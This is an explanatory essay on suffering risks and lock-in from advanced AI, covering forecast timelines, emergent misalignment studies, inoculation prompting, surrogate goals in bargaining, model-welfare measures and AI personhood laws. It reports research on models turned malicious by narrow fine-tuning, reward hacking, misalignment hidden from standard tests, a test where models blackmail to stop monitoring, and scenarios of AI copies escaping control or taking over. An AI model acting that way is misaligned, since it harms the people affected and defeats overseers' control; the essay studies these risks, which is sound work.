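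In the fast history, AI advances at about three-quarters of the pace in the scenario *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project calculates that, at that pace, a leading company would prefer its AI to its human programmers by mid-2027. By about 2029, AI does nearly all AI research, and by 2031 it outperforms the best experts at most computer work. Leaders can then automate most of officials' work, but there are too few robots to replace the police.

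In this scenario, research advances faster than construction. By 2033, one government or company has a large lead and knows how to give its AI systems lasting goals. Over the next few years, robots staff its police, mines and chip factories, and in 2036 its machines can keep running without people. If someone has designed a very light self-copying machine by then, the first probe could leave the Solar System before 2040.

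The slow history combines forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts with Lee's. AI matches strong professionals at office work around 2050. Governments automate surveillance and paperwork, then add machine police as robots improve. By the mid-2060s, AI reaches Lee's intermediate stage, in which it could run a whole society by directing people through earpieces. Machines can do without people in 2076, and nobody leaves the Solar System until the 22nd century.

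In the slow history, a ruler could have machine police for ten years or more before anyone knows how to keep the machines' goals from changing. Such a regime might be terrible, but it would still face succession, drifting values and dependence on millions of workers it could not replace. In the fast history, the first ruler with enough machine police might already have the means to make the regime permanent.

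Hidden copies of an AI system would also have very different odds of survival in the two histories. If some escaped human control in 2027, they would have to survive on human-maintained hardware for nine years in the fast history and 49 years in the slow one.

In the fast history, a group might launch a probe before any government could watch every launch site. In the slow history, governments have automated surveillance for decades before anyone can leave. They could use it to stop a sadistic group from escaping or people from fleeing a tyranny.

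### Multiplying the probabilities

All the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose there is a 70% chance that by 2036 AI agents can run an institution without people, and an 80% chance that, if so, machines can also maintain themselves by then. Together these give 56%, in line with Cotra's view that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Suppose also that if machines reach this point, there is a 20% chance that someone, or some AI system, eventually succeeds in making an arrangement permanent. Finally, suppose there is a 5% chance that the arrangement contains great suffering. The chance of locked-in suffering by this route is

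0.70 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0056

or about 1 in 180.

Cotra's overall estimate already includes the chance that the agents never become capable enough, so using it as the second number and multiplying it by 70% would count that chance twice.

Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, so his chance for 2036 should be lower still. But as Cotra reminded him in their debate, he had said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. The first number can therefore stay the same while the second falls to, say, 5%:

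0.70 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00035

That is about 1 in 2,900, or 16 times lower.

Most of this difference is about timing. Lee puts the chance that AI eventually becomes self-sufficient at 80–90%. At 85%, with the last two numbers unchanged, the eventual risk is 0.85%, which is higher than the figure for Cotra's 2036 machines. A long delay lowers the eventual risk only if people use the time to make a successful attempt less likely or its result less cruel.

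The example also leaves out regimes that keep human workers. Such regimes could cause great suffering for generations before machines could maintain themselves, and some might last long enough to replace their workers with machines.

A more serious error is to estimate each condition separately and multiply the results as if they were independent. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, capable agents, machine enforcement and self-maintaining hardware each have a 90% chance of arriving by 2036. If it is slow, each has a 10% chance. Each condition then has an overall chance of 50%, and multiplying three of these gives 12.5%. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

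0.5 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.365

The chance of all three is nearly three times as high as multiplying their separate probabilities would give, because the same fast progress would bring about all three.

This also affects how people should respond to news. If capable agents arrived by 2036, the chance that progress was fast would rise from 50% to 90%, and the chance of self-maintaining hardware from 50% to 82%. If the agents did not arrive by then, the chance of the hardware would fall to 18%. Real conditions are less tightly linked than these. Lee, for example, expects robots to lag far behind software, so rapid progress in office work would change his forecast for chip factories much less.

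Fast progress could also raise the third number in the chain, because opponents would have less time to organise before a leading group became too powerful to stop. Its effect on the fourth is harder to guess. A hurried group might not consider whether its digital workers could suffer, but it might also have had less time to build anything that exploited them.

### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people planning their careers around AI should focus on the date after which they can no longer do much to reduce the risk, not the day when machines take political control. They could lose that ability years before anyone deploys superhuman AI.

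He gives three examples. In one, a company has contained a superhuman system but does not know how to make it safe, and rivals are about to build their own. There is too little time to convince them of the danger, so the outcome is settled even if the takeover takes years. In another, weaker AI has spread through the economy and is so profitable that proposals to slow it down or keep it out of powerful positions are politically hopeless. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so hostile that no government will take the risk seriously.

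The same can happen with lock-in. Suppose that in 2029, when only a few thousand digital minds exist and nobody knows whether they can suffer, a legislature makes them the property of the companies that run them. By 2036 there are billions, and their owners are the richest people in the country and the largest donors to its politicians. Machines that could make the arrangement permanent might not exist until 2050, but reformers would have had by far their best chance before 2036.

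Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists early events that could have this kind of effect, including the goals developers give the first human-level AI systems, the first laws on digital beings, the rules for dividing up resources in space, and whether today's most powerful countries remain democratic. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have influenced the distant future, if the United States builds superintelligence first and has AI enforce their constitutional values.

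AI companies are already making decisions about ownership and access. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with models that customers can use only through the developer's servers, and argues that each approach is already shaping how the industry develops. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back, even if it stops releasing new models.

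AI could also let governments make threats or promises that they could never withdraw. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a country that commits to retaliate against the use of weapons of mass destruction, even if doing so would harm its own people. If leaders handed such a commitment to machines during a crisis, their successors might be unable to cancel it.

The point of no return depends on who is acting. A small campaign group might be unable to change a law that a major government could still change, and political support for a reform can collapse and later recover. Kokotajlo adds that influence might decline over several years, and that this may already have begun.

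People might also fail to notice when the window closes. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody can tell whether the few remaining human workers are essential. She thinks AI might control the world while still depending on people for important physical tasks, so opponents who waited for clear evidence that it was self-sufficient could wait too long.

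The window is already open for work on law and ownership. Other work cannot start until the relevant systems exist. For example, nobody can test how well an AI system keeps its goals over many years before building one that can act for that long. In the fast history, the window might close between about 2029, when AI takes over AI research, and 2033, when one group has both a large lead and the means to make its goals last. In the slow history, it could stay open into the 2060s or 2070s. In either history, it could close much earlier if a decision like the one about digital property gave lasting power to people with a strong interest in continuing the suffering.

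### Would later actors have time to act?

The opposing view is that suffering on the largest scale requires mature technology, so most of the important decisions are far off. Billions of digital minds would need enormous numbers of chips, and cruelty on many planets would need machines that nobody can yet build. Before then, people might learn whether software can suffer, how to read an AI system's reasoning, and which groups are most dangerous, and they would have AI to help them.

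Finnveden and colleagues provide some support for this. They allow for a delay between AGI and lasting institutions, and they describe a society that first makes itself stable for a few decades and then spends hundreds of years deciding which values to preserve. If many people took part in that decision, they would have plenty of time to notice a practice that caused great suffering.

If an abusive industry doubles in size every year, it causes about 1,000 times as much suffering in its first 20 years as in its first ten. Reformers who ended it after ten years would still prevent 99.9% of the suffering it would otherwise have caused by year 20.

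But they would need the power to end it, and they might have lost that power long before the industry became large. The people they opposed would also have better information. MacAskill expects advanced AI to help leaders predict events and avoid the mistakes that brought down earlier regimes, so a sadistic ruler with this help might be harder to remove.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest where people cause suffering out of ignorance and power is still widely shared, and weakest where a small group already knows about the suffering and either wants it or profits from it.

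### How likely is lock-in this century?

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. In an online discussion, MacAskill called it quite a bit more likely than extinction. Someone who replied to him leaned toward the opposite view but said they hadn't thought much about it.

Comparing the chances of lock-in and extinction is of little use without a figure for extinction, and *Beyond Existential Risk* does not give one for this century. The comparison also has to leave extinction out of lock-in, since Finnveden and colleagues count extinction as an example of it. Lock-in would still include good outcomes, such as permanent protection for basic rights. Its overall chance could therefore be much higher than that of stable totalitarianism, which 80,000 Hours puts at less than 1% over roughly the next century.

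MacAskill's case begins with the high chance that people will build AGI this century. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. Because AI would improve faster and faster, he expects even a small lead to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. New weapons and ideologies would give its leaders reasons to tighten surveillance, at least temporarily. If technology also stopped them from ageing, they could hold power as long as they wanted, so even purely selfish leaders would have a reason to make their rule permanent.

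Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could speed up wars and shifts of power so much that a person might live through a lot of turmoil in a single year. Leaders might have to make society much more stable just to survive into old age. Once they had done that, they could extend the stability with fairly few additional resources. Finnveden and colleagues expect getting rivals to agree to be a much bigger obstacle than the resources required.

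They also argue that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly do so eventually. This argument is strong for the very long run but weak for this century. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% over a thousand years but only about 7% by 2100. Lock-in would be more likely than not by 2100 only if the annual chance averaged above 0.9%. The argument for this century therefore depends on AI greatly raising the annual chance.

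Many people have tried to establish permanent rule, but no attempt has lasted even a few thousand years. MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not show that change will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison is fair but limited, because everyone knows that a roulette wheel slows down, and the dispute is about whether history will too.

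Nobody has a track record of forecasting lock-in, because no machine-run lock-in has happened. Forecasters' records on AI are short and mixed. *AI 2027* describes much of its scenario as guesswork, though it also claims an excellent forecasting record for its team. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI had advanced 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted, but the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months.

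The scenario did better on technology than on politics. Its account of AI automating programming in early 2026 held up well. But it had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group thinks it would have heard if that had happened. The group's largest measured error was about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. Lock-in depends heavily on what governments and the public do, so success in predicting AI's coding ability is only weak support for a forecast that lock-in will happen, or for a confident forecast that it won't.

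## Prevention work that can pay off within a few years

In the fast history, the window could close between about 2029 and 2033. Anyone who wants to act before then would have to work mainly with the companies that now lead AI development. Those companies' training methods will shape the first systems that can do most AI research, and these systems will help design their successors. If a successor later gains lasting power, any cruel disposition or reckless way of handling threats it has might become permanent.

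The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London charity that tries to reduce s-risks, works on both problems. AI companies could also prepare for the possibility that their own models can suffer.

### Why malice matters more than ordinary misalignment

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Most such goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI whose only goal was to make as many chips as possible might kill everyone in its way, but it would have no reason to keep its victims alive and in pain. It could still create an s-risk as a side effect, called an incidental s-risk. A malicious AI would cause suffering on purpose, so it would have a reason to keep its victims alive.

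As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one in 20 AI systems that seize power is malicious, and that half of the malicious ones cause suffering on an enormous scale, compared with 2% of the others. The overall chance of such suffering is then 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 4.4%. If developers prevented malice and nothing else, it would fall to 2%, so they would more than halve the risk without solving the general problem of misalignment. Solving that problem might not be enough anyway, as DiGiovanni points out, since an AI could faithfully obey a sadist.

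Spite is milder than sadism. A spiteful agent will accept a loss to make someone else lose more. If *x* is its own gain and *y* is the other party's, it tries to maximise *x* − *sy*, where *s* measures how spiteful it is. With *s* at 0.5, it would give up one unit to make the other party lose more than two.

Some kinds of training might not distinguish spite from ordinary self-interest. In a constant-sum game, the players divide a fixed total, say 100, so *y* = 100 − *x*. The spiteful agent maximises (1 + *s*)*x* − 100*s*, which is highest when *x* is highest, whatever the value of *s*. A selfish agent and a spiteful one would therefore play identically and earn the same reward. Their behaviour would differ only in situations where both sides could gain or lose together.

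The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* that it has studied whether reinforcement learning on such games makes models spiteful. In December 2025 it described the work as unpublished, and no paper appears to have followed. The nearest published study, *neuralFOMO* (2025), had eight language models allocate points between themselves and others. Llama-4-Maverick showed the clearest signs of envy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently chose the option that gave them a relative advantage, while citing mutual benefit as the reason. Choices over points in a short game are weak evidence about what an AI would do with real power.

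### How narrow training can produce a malicious model

There is much more evidence that developers can make a model malicious by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, including researchers at the Center, fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it.

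*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. Misaligned behaviour rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on a test of truthfulness and 13.4 on a general test of alignment.

Insecure code is one of many triggers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

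Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They split its internal activity into about 2.1 million features and found one they called a "toxic persona", which had become more active in every misaligned version. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did the same with four open-weight models and raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web pages for the text most closely connected with the features and found stories about villains and domination. A model may therefore learn what a villain is like from ordinary text, then adopt that character when its training rewards one kind of bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment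 Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to behave badly in general more easily than in one specific way.

The size of the effect varies widely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training the small open model OLMo 3 7B on bad advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from under 5% to over 40%. But in *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, because the training also included ordinary chat. Another experiment found no effect from training Qwen3-32B on insecure code. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, training on insecure code lowered the alignment scores of all four models tested, including much larger Qwen models.

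A commenter on the LessWrong post *model organisms for emergent misalignment* disputes that the misalignment is broad, because much of it appears in answers to requests for advice. The results for OLMo partly support this objection. The model gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which resemble its training data, but also to questions about its worldview.

A more important limitation for s-risks is that these experiments mostly measure what a model says in a short conversation. Some studies give the model a chance to act, for example by blackmailing someone to prevent the installation of a monitoring system. That scenario tests whether a model will harm people to protect itself, but not whether it would spend resources on cruelty that brought it no other benefit.

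### Inoculation prompting

Developers can prevent much of this misalignment with *inoculation prompting*. They add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests this works because the instruction already explains the behaviour, so training changes the model's general character less.

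In a simple demonstration, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but often still used capitals.

They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples that cause emergent misalignment. This almost eliminated the misalignment for three kinds of data: insecure code, *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score), and unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the examples.

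A separate study, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), used the method against four other problems, including flattery and toxic replies. Instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually prevented more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90, so developers can choose a good instruction in advance. Small changes in wording can matter, though. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence with "respond" in place of "behave". Safety-trained models may also refuse to follow such instructions, which in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to produce the bad behaviour at all.

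These studies used fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Researchers at Anthropic found that inoculation also worked with reinforcement learning, and more reliably than the other remedies they tried. Replications outside Anthropic have had conflicting results. One found no measurable benefit, but *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that inoculated versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B scored about the same as versions that had never learned to cheat.

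A company could add such an instruction as soon as its next training run. But this would reduce suffering only if the company keeps using the method as training changes, the method works on much more capable systems, and the malice it prevents is the kind that would have led to large-scale cruelty.

### What later training could undo

A developer can inoculate a model only against training that the developer controls. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could be protected in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to express this view and defended it in debate, but it still learned to cheat when they gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests.

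The protection backfired, as the four models trained on the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while five models trained without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, there would be a 1 in 126 chance that the four models trained on them would have the four highest scores. The same technique did link reward hacking to new ethical opinions. Jose and Stastny suggest that it can create an association but does not easily replace one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character.

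A model can also remain misaligned after it appears to be fixed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless examples. The model passed the standard tests at every proportion of insecure code, but when given an instruction about programming, it gave more misaligned answers as that proportion rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed similar patterns. *Activation Oracles* included ordinary chat in its training, so the low rates it reported could conceal some misalignment.

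Inoculated models have the same weakness. Tan and colleagues brought back emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by telling it "You write secure code", and they do not fully understand why this works. Training a model to behave more consistently could also strengthen a bad disposition it already has, as the title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) suggests.

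Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training a model on insecure code. This is encouraging for a company that notices the problem, but it also shows how easily training can change a model's character. Anyone who holds the weights could use a few thousand bad examples to make the model misaligned. Work on personas can reduce accidental malice, but it cannot stop an owner from deliberately training a cruel system.

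### Redirecting threats to a harmless target

Work on personas would not prevent AI systems from threatening one another for purely strategic reasons. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how the parties bargain so that none of them ends up worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. If *p* is the parties' original way of bargaining and *f* is the change, then

*u<sub>i</sub>*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(*p*)

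for every party *i* and every *p* under consideration, where *u<sub>i</sub>* is how good the outcome is for that party.

The main example is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in 2016, and Baumann published the first account of it a year later.

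Suppose AI system A protects a population of digital people, and system B holds copies of some of them. B demands 30 units of A's resources and threatens to torture the copies if A refuses. B would lose 10 units by carrying out the torture, and A considers the torture as bad as losing 100. A gives in 70% of the time. Otherwise it refuses, wrongly expecting B to back down, and B tortures the copies.

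Now suppose that, before B makes any threat, A gives itself a strong dislike of anyone overwriting an archive of random numbers. Nobody uses the archive, and overwriting it would take 9 units of B's computing power. A also makes sure it will give in to threats against the archive exactly as often as to threats against the copies. The table shows A's losses, measured by its original values.

| | B threatens the copies | B threatens the archive |
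|---|---|---|
| A gives in (70%) | A loses 30, B gains 30 | A loses 30, B gains 30 |
| A refuses (30%) | A loses 100, B loses 10 | A loses nothing, B loses 9 |
| Average | A loses 51, B gains 18 | A loses 21, B gains 18.3 |

B does slightly better by threatening the archive, so it has no reason to threaten the copies. A hands over resources as often as before, but when bargaining fails, B overwrites some random numbers instead of torturing anyone.

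This works only if A really treats the two threats alike. If A refused 90% of threats against the archive because they were harmless, B would lose an average of 5.1 units by making them and would go back to threatening the copies.

It also works less well if B enjoys cruelty. If B valued the torture itself at 5 units, threatening the copies would gain it an average of 19.5 units, more than threatening the archive would. A could respond by choosing an archive that took only 4 units to overwrite. But if B valued the torture at more than the 10 units needed to carry it out, it would torture the copies whatever A did. How well surrogate goals work therefore depends partly on whether work against malicious personas succeeds.

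Another kind of safe Pareto improvement changes what happens after talks fail. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which one party demands half of the influence over a future AI's values, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree in advance to fight without the device if they reach no deal. Both could keep their demands, and they would not have to agree on what division is fair.

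### What AI companies would have to do

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, since everyone benefits from them. He is far from certain, because people or early AI systems could rule them out by mistake.

For example, a company might forbid its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. He thinks this would add little risk of misalignment, but an AI might use the exception to change its values for other reasons, so a company would have to define it very narrowly.

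Agents might also refuse an improvement that would help them. One party may fear that the other will demand more once failure does less harm, much as insured people may take more risks. The parties might prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so an AI that thought of the idea late could be unable to use it.

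The Center would ask companies to take modest steps, such as including good explanations of safe Pareto improvements in training data, checking whether their models recommend irreversible commitments, and consulting a list of mistakes to avoid before giving an AI authority to negotiate. It spent part of 2025 drafting such proposals and planned to turn them into specific requests in 2026. The theory has taken a decade to reach this stage, but a company could act on most of the proposals within months.

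The evidence is almost entirely theoretical. A 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and colleagues proves that agents would choose certain safe Pareto improvements, but the proof assumes that they can verify exactly what each other has committed to do in different situations. No one has tested this with AI systems that have real power at stake. DiGiovanni says current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

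Training models to bargain differently could also backfire. If it made them demand more, conflict would become more likely, and if it made them demand less, others could exploit them. The Center therefore plans to correct clear mistakes in reasoning and leave models' general style of bargaining alone. Even a successful correction might not last, since a company could later undo it without noticing by training its models to negotiate hard.

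### Company measures on the welfare of models

Anthropic started a research programme on the possible welfare of its models in April 2025. In August, it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November, it promised to keep the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 treats the model's moral status as an open question. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety also listed AI wellbeing among its latest research topics in June (CAIS, 2026).

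A company can introduce measures like these within months, but without a reliable test for sentience, nobody can show that the measures reduce suffering. Even if models can suffer, the direct effect is probably small, because few conversations are abusive enough to qualify and a model cannot leave its own training. The measures matter more as precedents, because a company that already takes seriously the possibility that models suffer may be more willing to look for painless designs before it runs billions of copies and depends on the income from them.

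None of these measures commits Anthropic to avoid building minds that suffer. Such a commitment would have to state what evidence would trigger it and what the company would then stop doing, because otherwise the company could always reply that the science was unsettled. The commitment would bind only the companies that made it, and competitors might gain customers by ignoring the issue.

Welfare measures could also do harm. A company might train its models to say they are content, which would remove the most obvious warning sign without changing anything else. Stored weights could let later generations make amends to a model that had suffered, but they would also let whoever controlled the files run it again and mistreat it. And if stories about villains help create malicious personas, training text about AI systems that people have wronged might encourage vengeful ones. That last risk is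 speculative, but a company could test for it before adding such text.

### A very small field

The Center's 2025 publications included its contribution to the original work on emergent misalignment, two more papers on its causes, and the study of inoculation prompting led by Tan. The Center also wrote guidance on avoiding mistakes in AI bargaining and developed ways to judge when an intervention is safe to carry out, though most of the work on interventions remains private.

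A handful of people did this work. The Center on Long-Term Risk aimed to hire three researchers in 2025, according to its *2025 Plans*. Its review mentions one, Tan, who joined from a summer fellowship with four places. The executive director stepped down in January, and the research director left in August.

For 2026, the Center wanted to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and someone to coordinate its community. It asked donors for the $400,000 it still needed to meet its target budget. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* sought $3.9 million to expand its work until June 2027 on a wider range of subjects, including AI-enabled coups, digital rights and space governance. Other groups are also concerned with s-risks, but if the Center's plans are typical, one or two new researchers would noticeably enlarge the field.

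## Prevention work that needs decades

A company can change how it trains a model within months, but persuading a society to outlaw a profitable cruelty usually takes far longer. In 1964, Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* drew the British public's attention to battery cages for hens. The European Union banned them in 1999 and gave farmers until 2012 to comply, 48 years after the book. Thirteen member states still missed the deadline. Farmers may still use cages that have a perch and a nest and give each hen about a fifth more space than a sheet of A4 paper.

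A campaign for digital minds that began in 2026 and moved at the same pace would win a law in 2061, which would take effect in 2074. That would be decades too late in the fast history and only just in time in the slow one, where machines can do without people in 2076. Some countries move faster. Swiss voters approved an animal protection law in 1978 that ended battery cages by the end of 1991.

### The case for broad work

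Tobias Baumann argues for slow, broad work in his book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), and Magnus Vinding, who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with him, takes a similar view. People today know little about which technologies or leaders will create the worst risks. Later people will know much more but, as DiGiovanni points out, they will have less time to prepare. People today can therefore help most by building things that take a long time, such as knowledge, humane attitudes, sound institutions and a community of researchers.

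According to Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), Baumann thinks some s-risks are as hard to imagine now as nuclear war was in ancient Greece. An ancient Greek who could not have drafted a nuclear arms-control treaty could still have improved how cities settled disputes.

Suppose an s-risk has ten equally likely causes. A project that halves the risk from one of them lowers the total by 5%. A broad project that lowers the risk from each cause by 5% does equally well, and might also help against causes that nobody has thought of. But it is hard to know whether a broad project has any effect, since its results are small and spread over many years.

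Baumann focuses most on moral advocacy because he expects future people's values to be among the strongest influences on the far future. Vinding stresses cooperation with people who have other values. If one group lobbies against space exploration and another lobbies for it, their efforts may cancel out. DiGiovanni, drawing on Vinding, recommends arguments that open-minded people would welcome even if they disagree about how much suffering matters.

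### Concern for animals and digital minds

*Moral circle expansion* means getting people to consider the interests of more kinds of beings. It could prevent many incidental s-risks, because these depend on indifference.

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has surveyed US attitudes to AI since 2021. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) uses 3,500 responses from one round in 2021 and two in 2023. Moral concern for AI was higher in 2021 than the researchers had predicted, and it rose significantly by 2023.

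Support for banning the development of sentient AI has also grown, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, leaving out people with no opinion. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report the latest figure in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. It comes from a survey of 1,099 adults chosen to match the US population, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. When they put the same question to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, only 57% supported a ban. The gap between the two samples is about as large as the rise in support since 2021.

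People might support a ban out of fear of sentient machines rather than concern for them. They can also express support in a survey without changing their behavior. In 2017, the Sentience Institute found that 47% of US adults supported a ban on slaughterhouses, yet about 90% of its 2024 sample ate meat without any dietary restriction.

Moral circle expansion could also backfire. DiGiovanni warns that people who see digital lives as valuable might create far more of them, including some that are miserable. An AI trained to care about many kinds of minds could also do more harm if a training error reversed its goal. Rozas judges such outcomes much less plausible than the benefits, but there is no data on either side. Campaigners could reduce the first danger by arguing specifically against suffering, without encouraging people to fill the universe with digital life.

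### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under the law, including a company. AI systems are not legal persons in the United States, and legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep it that way. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that four of these bills have become law.

| State | Year | Effect of the law |
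|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Bars personhood for AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Defines "person" for the purposes of state law |
| Utah | 2024 | Stops government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for AI, animals and nature, among others |
| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" |

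AI Frontiers describes all four as bans, but North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill before passing it (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. It apparently did not become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a new law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI regulations.

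These laws have little immediate effect because AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood in individual cases. Legislatures can repeal them, so they are not a lock-in. But *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) found no expiry date or required scientific review in any of the laws and bills it examined. It proposes that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific report trigger a new debate.

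The Regulatory Review also warns that officials may treat the question as closed. In 1996, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. This did not outlaw research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose because the state AI laws do not restrict research funding.

The law could give digital minds some protection without making them legal persons. Britain outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, and cattle are still not legal persons there. A state that denies AI personhood could also make it a crime to torment a digital mind. Bills in Ohio and Missouri that declare AI incapable of sentience would be a bigger obstacle, because a cruelty law needs a victim who can suffer.

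Full personhood would carry risks of its own. AI Frontiers notes that an AI system with property rights might gather great wealth and power, and that a company could create huge numbers of voters by copying an AI system that can vote. Protection from cruelty would carry much smaller risks of this kind.

### When campaigns provoke a backlash

Liebman sees the Idaho and Utah laws as reactions to campaigns for the rights of animals, nature and AI. Idaho passed its law before the release of ChatGPT, when AI received little attention in the debate. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a state legislator introduced a bill to deny legal status to a long list of nonhuman things, including AI and the weather. Although the river campaign's organisers were not opposed to AI, their campaign may therefore have made it harder to protect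 digital minds.

Sponsors of other bills have different motives. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wanted to stop companies from blaming their AI for harm such as a self-driving car crash, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). Campaigners could support that aim and still ask for the bill to include an expiry date.

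The danger of backlash affects which causes are worth taking up. *How can we reduce s-risks?* (Baumann, 2021) leaves out proposals likely to cause great controversy, such as trying to stop technological progress altogether. But if advocates avoid all publicity, legislators may hear from only one side and may assume there is no other.

### The science of consciousness

A law against tormenting digital minds would be hard to enforce if nobody could tell which systems can suffer. Consciousness research moves slowly. In 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and Koch conceded in 2023.

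Scientists have begun to test rival theories of consciousness directly. The international Cogitate Consortium had supporters of two leading theories agree in advance on what each predicted, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. The results, published in 2025 after about seven years of work, contradicted important predictions of both theories.

Even a successful theory of human consciousness might not settle whether software can be conscious. Asking the software helps little, because language models learn to describe feelings from human writing. The Regulatory Review reports a survey of 582 AI researchers in which the median estimate was a roughly one-in-four chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It also says no current system is a strong candidate under any leading theory.

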